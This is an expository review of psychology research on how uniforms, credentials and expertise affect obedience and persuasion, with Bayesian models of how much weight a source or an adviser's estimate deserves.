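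Medical staff still sometimes obey a mistaken doctor. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, half of the 48 paediatric resuscitation teams followed an incorrect drug order from a senior physician who was secretly working with the researchers.

### The guard's uniform

Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, had men dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stop pedestrians and tell them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard than with the civilian or the milkman, which shows that wearing a uniform was not enough by itself to produce the guard's effect.

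A second experiment used only the order about the dime. After giving it, the man either stayed to watch or walked away, and the guard was no less effective when he left. Cialdini reports that in that case 92% of pedestrians obeyed the guard and 42% obeyed the civilian. According to Bonsor's *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, the experiment had 48 participants. If they were divided evenly among the four conditions, each group had 12 people, and the percentages match 11 of 12 and 5 of 12. With groups that small, the direction of the result is fairly secure but the size of the gap is uncertain.

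Bickman reasoned that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy, the belief that he had a right to give such orders. But the students who answered Bickman's questionnaires did not rate the guard as more legitimate or more powerful than the milkman. Either way, the guard had no special knowledge to offer, and the experiment did not show that pedestrians who handed over a dime had changed their minds about anything.

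Cialdini's other examples have the same limitation. In Texas, three and a half times as many pedestrians followed a man across the street against the light when he wore a business suit as when he wore work clothes. In the San Francisco area, half of the motorists blocked by a luxury car at a green light never honked, while nearly all honked at an economy car. One experiment with titles did measure a belief. Researchers introduced the same visitor to one class of Australian students as a Cambridge student, to another as a professor, and to others at ranks in between. Students who were told he was a professor estimated his height at two and a half inches more than those who were told he was a student. But this was a judgment about the man, and the experiment did not test whether the title made his statements more convincing.

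### Credentials and belief

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, directly tested how credentials affect persuasion. Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a man's illness. The researchers varied the strength of an expert witness's credentials and the complexity of his testimony. Strong credentials made the witness more persuasive when his testimony was complex but had little effect when it was simple. Because the jurors all had the same task, the difference came from their ability to follow the evidence. Chaiken's model predicts this reliance on credentials when people cannot evaluate an argument themselves.

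In *The Einstein Effect Provides Global Evidence for Scientific Source Credibility Effects*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In all 24 countries, people found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. Religious participants favoured the scientist too, though by a smaller margin. Because the statements contained no argument, the difference had to come from the label. As with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, however, the comparison cannot separate trust in one source from distrust of the other. Some participants may have thought gurus dishonest as well as ignorant.

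*Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with more ordinary authors. In three experiments, German-speaking participants read the same text, which claimed that nature-based measures alone could prevent natural disasters. They rated its credibility on a 7-point scale covering trustworthiness, truth and their agreement with it.

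In study 1, 203 people recruited through a university mailing list read a text whose author was described as either an experienced academic and international consultant or a person with no academic background who had become interested in the topic after a flood in their hometown. On average, participants rated the credibility of the academic's text at 4.85 and the layperson's at 4.47, a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. They had clearly noticed the credentials, since they rated the academic's expertise at 5.97 and the layperson's at 3.51, but this gap of about two and a half points came with a gap of less than half a point in credibility. The author's gender made no difference.

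Study 2 repeated the procedure with 182 people from an online work platform, who were older and had more varied education. They saw an equally large gap in expertise, but it had no reliable effect on credibility (*F* = 0.24). Ulsperger and colleagues suggest that students are more sensitive to academic achievement, and that the layperson's experience of flooding may have counted as another kind of expertise. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because a true effect of about 0.2 standard deviations would be compatible with both studies. The effect in study 2 was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.3, and study 1 had a similar margin.

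To separate the two kinds of expertise, Study 3 had 206 participants read about an author with academic expertise, personal experience of a major flood and flood prevention, both, or neither. Academic expertise raised credibility by 0.52 points (*p* = 0.002), while personal expertise had no reliable effect (−0.12, *p* = 0.459). Having both was not reliably better than having one. In the reported estimates, the academic scored about 0.4 points higher than an author with neither kind of expertise, and the flood survivor scored about 0.2 points lower, although groups of around 50 are too small to establish the second difference.

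Ulsperger and colleagues propose that readers can use a doctorate as a familiar cue at once, but have to work out whether someone's experience is relevant. A simpler possibility is that readers judged the relevance correctly. People who live through a flood learn a lot about floods, but little about whether restoring wetlands would prevent them everywhere. Ulsperger and colleagues themselves expect personal experience to count for more on topics such as mental illness.

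### Health claims on social media

In health, experience might compete with credentials, because patients know things about living with an illness that their doctors may not. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, combined 16 effect sizes from experiments in 10 papers. The experts were individuals such as physicians or groups such as public health agencies, and the non-experts were mostly ordinary users. Experts were more persuasive by an average of *g* = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.387), so the true average could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate.

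The results varied so much that the average describes few of them well. About 95% of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. Simmonds and colleagues' figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.36. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.20, the expert would be less persuasive than the layperson in nearly three settings out of ten. Some of this variation may come from how persuasion was measured. Simmonds and colleagues counted both changes in belief and ratings of the source's credibility as persuasion, but people can find a doctor credible without accepting a particular claim.

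In two of the papers, experts were less persuasive than laypeople when other cues clashed with their credentials. Lee and Sundar showed participants tweets about weight loss. A doctor's tweets were more persuasive than an ordinary user's when the account had many followers, and less persuasive when it had few. Walther and colleagues found a similar reversal for HIV testing advice. An expert who directed people to testing they could get immediately was more persuasive than a layperson, but an expert who recommended an unavailable smartphone app was less persuasive. Readers may expect more from an expert and so judge poor advice more harshly. Another possible explanation, based on the elaboration likelihood model, is that people read an expert more closely and notice that the advice is bad.

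Simmonds and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and the sample sizes, 63 for Lee and Sundar and 354 for Walther and colleagues, are another reason for caution. Two experiments by Borah and Xiao, with 892 participants in total, found no such interaction between expertise and the number of "likes" a post received. Heiss and colleagues, with 956 participants, found that citing a scientific source did not make an expert more persuasive. In the same study, viewers of a TikTok video considered a clinical psychologist in business-casual clothes less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom, although they rated the content about equally.

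Simmonds and colleagues consider three explanations for the small average effect. First, people may value the experience of ordinary users, but most of the experiments gave both sources the same message, so the layperson had no chance to describe any such experience. Second, people may distrust credentials online, where they are easy to fake. In that case, established health organisations should have done better than unfamiliar individual doctors, but the researchers found no reliable difference. Third, people may pay little attention to who is speaking. That would explain why the type of expert made no reliable difference, but not why a clash between cues would turn people against the expert.

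The average may also have been low because the comparison source was usually an ordinary user, not someone readers had reason to distrust. Credible sources had no advantage over unnamed ones in Kumkale and Albarracín's data, so much of the larger effect in older research may have come from discredited sources losing influence. Readers may initially find an anonymous user with no obvious motive to lie nearly as believable as a doctor.

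## How much weight people give experts, and how much they should

On social media, a doctor is on average only slightly more persuasive than an ordinary user. Readers may give doctors too little credit, or they may have good reason to doubt that these doctors knew much more than anyone else. Even if a physician changed three times as many minds as a faith healer, her audience could have been gullible or sensible. Before calling either response a mistake, researchers need to know how much a reasonable person would have changed their mind, which depends on how informative the source is.

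### A Bayesian standard

Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence, provides such a standard. A source's statement counts as evidence, much like a medical test result. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. A listener multiplies the old odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get the new odds.

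Suppose that a source asserts a claim whatever the truth with probability *b*, for bias. Otherwise the source gives an unbiased report, which is right with probability *a*, for accuracy. If the claim is true, the chance of hearing the source assert it is *b* + (1 − *b*)*a*. If it is false, the source may still assert it, out of bias or by honest mistake, with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*). So:

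likelihood ratio = (*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*) / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*))

The table applies the formula to three imaginary sources. In each case, the listener starts at even odds and hears the source assert the claim.

| Source | *a* | *b* | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial expert | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Impartial layperson | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Expert biased toward the claim | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.63 |

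Here a listener should believe the impartial expert far more than the layperson, so a 30-point gap between the two would not be a sign of gullibility. The biased expert knows as much as the impartial one but deserves little more weight than the layperson.

A biased expert becomes informative again when she speaks against her bias. Suppose a company toxicologist calls the company's sweetener safe half the time whatever she found, and otherwise reports her findings, which are right 90% of the time. If she calls it unsafe, bias cannot be the reason. The probability that she does so is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the sweetener is unsafe and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if it is safe. The ratio is again 9, so a listener who began at even odds should now be 90% sure that the sweetener is unsafe.

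The right response also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. Someone who gave a claim a 1% chance should raise that to only about 8% after hearing the impartial expert. She would still think the expert was probably wrong, even though she gave the expert's word its full weight.

### Whether people reason this way

In 2016, Harris, Hahn, Madsen and Hsu tested a Bayesian model with separate terms for expertise and trustworthiness. Participants read dialogues in which one character told another what a source had said, then judged on a scale from 0 to 100 what the listener should now believe. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) reports that the Bayesian model explained 80–90% of the variation in average answers across conditions.

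Young and de-Wit think this model fits politics poorly because it treats an untrustworthy source as one who tends to say the opposite of what he believes. It would class a politician who keeps defending his party's failed policies as unreliable, and so predict that he will wrongly criticise its successful ones, whereas anyone who follows politics would expect him to praise them. Young and de-Wit therefore built a model that includes the direction of a source's bias, with the same structure as the formula above.

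In Young and de-Wit's first study, 145 British participants read six dialogues about new policies in an imaginary democracy. The source in each dialogue was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and either consistently supported the government, consistently supported the opposition, or had no consistent allegiance. Participants first estimated each source's expertise, bias and political leaning. The researchers entered these estimates into the model and compared its predictions with what participants said the listener should believe. The predictions explained 95% of the variation between the averages in the 12 conditions, and were within about 10 points out of 100 of every average. They were much less accurate for individual answers, with a correlation of 0.61. As the model predicts, sources were more persuasive when they spoke against their own side.

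Relative to their own opinions of the sources, participants gave slightly too much weight to expertise and slightly too little to impartiality. Expertise changed their answers by about 3 points more than the model predicted, and impartiality by about 4 points less. Differences this small could come from errors in how people use a 0–100 scale.

A second study, with 724 participants, examined how people learn about a source. One character showed another a headline from an unfamiliar newspaper about a tax policy, along with what a team of neutral experts had found. She then showed him the same newspaper's headline about a crime policy. The model again predicted average beliefs about the crime policy well (88% of the variation), but it was much worse at predicting how participants revised their ratings of the newspaper's expertise (19%) and bias (27%). Whether the experts had supported the first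 headline did not reliably change how persuasive the second was. A newspaper that had praised one policy and criticised the other was 11 points more persuasive than one that had taken the same line on both, while the model predicted a difference of 3 points. Participants seem to have given the newspaper more credit for appearing even-handed than for having been right.

Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, tested the Bayesian approach against the theory that people rely on the source mainly when they give a message little thought. In their study, 260 people read about a woman choosing between two products, such as two pairs of headphones, and a man who recommended one of them. The woman was either knowledgeable and highly motivated or neither. The strength of the man's argument and his reliability, which also varied,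 both affected how likely participants thought she was to take his advice, whether or not she was motivated and knowledgeable. Adding her motivation and knowledge to a statistical model raised the share of variance explained only from 55% to 56%. The Bayesian predictions fitted the answers closely (*R*² = 0.85).

This is a fairly weak test of the elaboration likelihood model, which concerns how much thought people themselves give a message. Participants read about a motivated shopper, but the study didn't vary their own motivation. Their answers show what they expect of careful and careless shoppers, and people may not know that carelessness changes what persuades them. Madsen and Wong acknowledge that dialogues about other people may not be an ideal way to vary elaboration. They also used two statements to describe the man's honesty and expertise but changed only one to vary his argument,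 which may be why the source mattered more than the argument.

A good fit in any of these studies shows that people's conclusions are consistent with their own estimates of the source, not that those estimates are accurate. Suppose a man thinks his astrologer is right 90% of the time and, after hearing her prediction, becomes 90% sure of it. He has followed the formula exactly, but if she is right only half the time, her prediction should not have changed his belief at all. Researchers can detect this error only when they know how accurate the source is, so they use questions with known answers.

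### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment on advice, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, her adviser says 140 and she settles on 112, she has moved 12 of the 40 units toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.3.

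The best weight depends on how accurate each person is. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low, their errors are unrelated, and the adviser's typical error is half of hers. If her typical error is *s* and she gives the advice weight *w*, the average squared error of her final answer is

(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²(*s*/2)²

This is smallest when 1 − *w* = *w*/4, which gives *w* = 0.8, so she should have answered 132. The same calculation gives *w* = 0.5 for an adviser as accurate as she is and *w* = 0.2 for one whose typical error is twice hers.

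The next table shows how much a poor choice of weight costs someone whose own typical error is 20.

| Weight given to advice | Typical error with an expert adviser (error 10) | Typical error with an equal adviser (error 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A person who gives an adviser's estimate a weight of 0.3 does nearly as well as she would with the best weight, if the adviser is only as accurate as she is. If the adviser is an expert, the same weight makes her typical error 60% larger than necessary, and she would do better to copy the expert's estimate.

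The assumption that errors are unrelated matters less than one might expect. People who learned from the same sources often make the same mistakes, so combining their estimates helps less. But if her errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's, the best weight for the expert's estimate would rise from 0.8 to 1, because her own estimate would add nothing useful.

### Why people give advice too little weight

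In the four studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice and how much they were willing to pay for it. People discounted advice relative to their own opinion, which the researchers call egocentric discounting. In experiments of this type, people move about 40% of the way toward the advice on average, and nearly half of the way when the researcher describes the adviser as an expert. A weight of one-half is right for an adviser who is no better than oneself, so if the expert is twice as accurate, people are giving her far too little weight. But participants can't tell from the label alone how much more accurate she is.

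An average can hide different responses. If 40% of participants ignored the advice and the rest moved halfway towards it, the average weight would be 0.3, although nobody had chosen 0.3. In a recent meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues therefore separated whether people declined, adopted or compromised from how far they moved when they compromised. Across over 100,000 observations from 49 studies, compromise was the most common response, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it completely, which is sensible when the adviser is only as good as they are but makes their judgments less accurate when the adviser is much better.

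The usual explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind somebody else's. In the example above, the participant remembers why she said 100 but doesn't know why the adviser said 140. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe this explanation and add that people lose more accuracy when several opinions are available, because they give the advisers' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, that weight should rise from 0.67 for two advisers to 0.89 for eight.

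Reputation may also lead people to give advice too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. An adviser who is usually right but occasionally makes a conspicuous mistake could then have less influence than her record deserves.

People may also judge the adviser by the advice. Himmelstein (2022) describes an experiment in which participants estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Discounting advice that is very different from one's own estimate is partly reasonable, since a large gap suggests a poor adviser. But the gap could equally suggest that one's own estimate is poor, and the less people know, the more seriously they should take that possibility.

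People may also discount advice in experiments because the habit serves them well elsewhere. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would do better in these experiments if they took more advice, but points out that trusting too readily outside the laboratory can do them serious harm. A financial adviser, for example, may earn a commission on what she recommends. In the Bayesian formula, people may be behaving as if *b* were well above zero in experiments where it is zero.

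These explanations are compatible, but how widely the result applies depends on which matters most. If people discount advice because they have their own reasons for an opinion, they should discount it less when they have not yet formed one. Kumkale and colleagues' pooled persuasion experiments fit this, since credible sources had their largest effect on people without a prior attitude. The same person could therefore give an expert too little weight on a question she has already answered and too much on a new one. Weighting advice well requires knowing who is better informed and by how much. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compare averaging estimates, choosing the better one, and weighting them by ability. Averaging has the advantage of requiring no judgement of ability.

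### When scientists disagree

Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, studied how readers weigh a scientist's dissent from a reported finding. They used 16 short articles based on real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. In each, one scientist reported a finding and another called it debatable. The dissenter was either an expert in the relevant field or an expert in another, such as a microbiologist commenting on evolutionary ecology. The articles also either gave the dissenter a stake in the matter, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills, or mentioned none. Participants rated their belief in the finding from 0 to 10.

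| Sample | Belief when the dissenter's expertise was relevant | Belief when it was unrelated | Effect of expertise (*d*) | Effect of a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 Australian students | 5.54 | 6.19 | 0.32 | *d* = 0.21 |
| 110 people online, 22 nationalities | 5.94 | 6.24 | 0.14 | Not reliable |
| 105 Australians online | 6.37 | 6.83 | 0.24 | Not reliable |

Relevant expertise made the dissent slightly more damaging in all three samples. The effect looks small compared with the Bayesian examples, where replacing a source who is right 60% of the time with one who is right 90% of the time changes belief by 30 percentage points. But it may be about right, because the dissenters only called the findings debatable and gave no reasons, and scientists call many true findings debatable. If a relevant expert would call 60% of false findings and 50% of true ones debatable, the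 likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and someone who was 80% sure of the finding should drop to about 77%.

People's responses to conflicts of interest are harder to defend. Someone who sells weight-loss pills has a reason to dispute an inconvenient finding whether or not it is true, so his dissent should do less damage than an independent scientist's. Only the students' beliefs reflected this. The Australians in the online sample trusted a dissenter less when he had a conflict (3.96 out of 10, compared with 4.95), so they did notice the conflicts to some extent, but they were no more confident in the finding he disputed. They also identified conflicts less accurately than relevant expertise.

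The materials may explain part of this failure. The articles indicated the conflicts only by giving the dissenter's affiliation, and some conflicts were commitments to a rival theory. A scientist with a rival theory has a motive to object but has probably also thought hard about the question, so readers could reasonably take the objection seriously.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman examined whether people's values affect whom they regard as an expert. They showed American adults a fictional scientist with a doctorate, a professorship at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, then asked whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. His credentials were the same for all readers, but some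 read that he considered the risk high and others that he considered it low. On climate change, readers with egalitarian and communitarian values were more likely to accept him as an expert when he called the risk high, while those with hierarchical and individualist values were more likely to do so when he called it low.

Kahan and his colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them. Disagreeing with friends about climate change can hurt a person's standing with them, while one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate. People therefore have more to gain from fitting in than from being right, and one way to fit in is to find fault with any scientist who contradicts the group.

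Bayesian reasoning can produce the same pattern without any such motive. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that climate change is a serious danger. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a scientist with these credentials is a real authority who is right 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that he is right only half the time on this topic. If he writes that the danger is serious, she should become 87% sure that he is an authority. If he writes that it is not, she should become only 59% sure, because a real authority would probably not say something she has good reason to think false. For a reader who starts out 90% sure that the danger is not serious, these two results are swapped.

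Young and de-Wit apply similar reasoning to political disagreement in general. If partisans explain their opponents' apparent errors as bias, they will discount whatever the opponents say next, and the two sides' views can move further apart even though neither is trying to protect an identity. As an example of people inferring bias from a statement they disagree with, they cite Zhang's finding that Republicans considered the journal *Nature* more biased after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Their own experiments do not test this account of polarisation, because they used an imaginary country to keep real loyalties from affecting the results.

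Kahan and his colleagues assigned the scientist's position at random, but they could not assign people's values or the beliefs that came with them, so their result fits both readings. Motives could also have made the reader 90% sure in the first place. Her judgement of the scientist would then follow correctly from a belief she had no good reason to hold. To find out whether motives also distort the judgement itself, researchers would have to measure how sure each reader was beforehand and check whether she marked the scientist down by more than that belief could justify.
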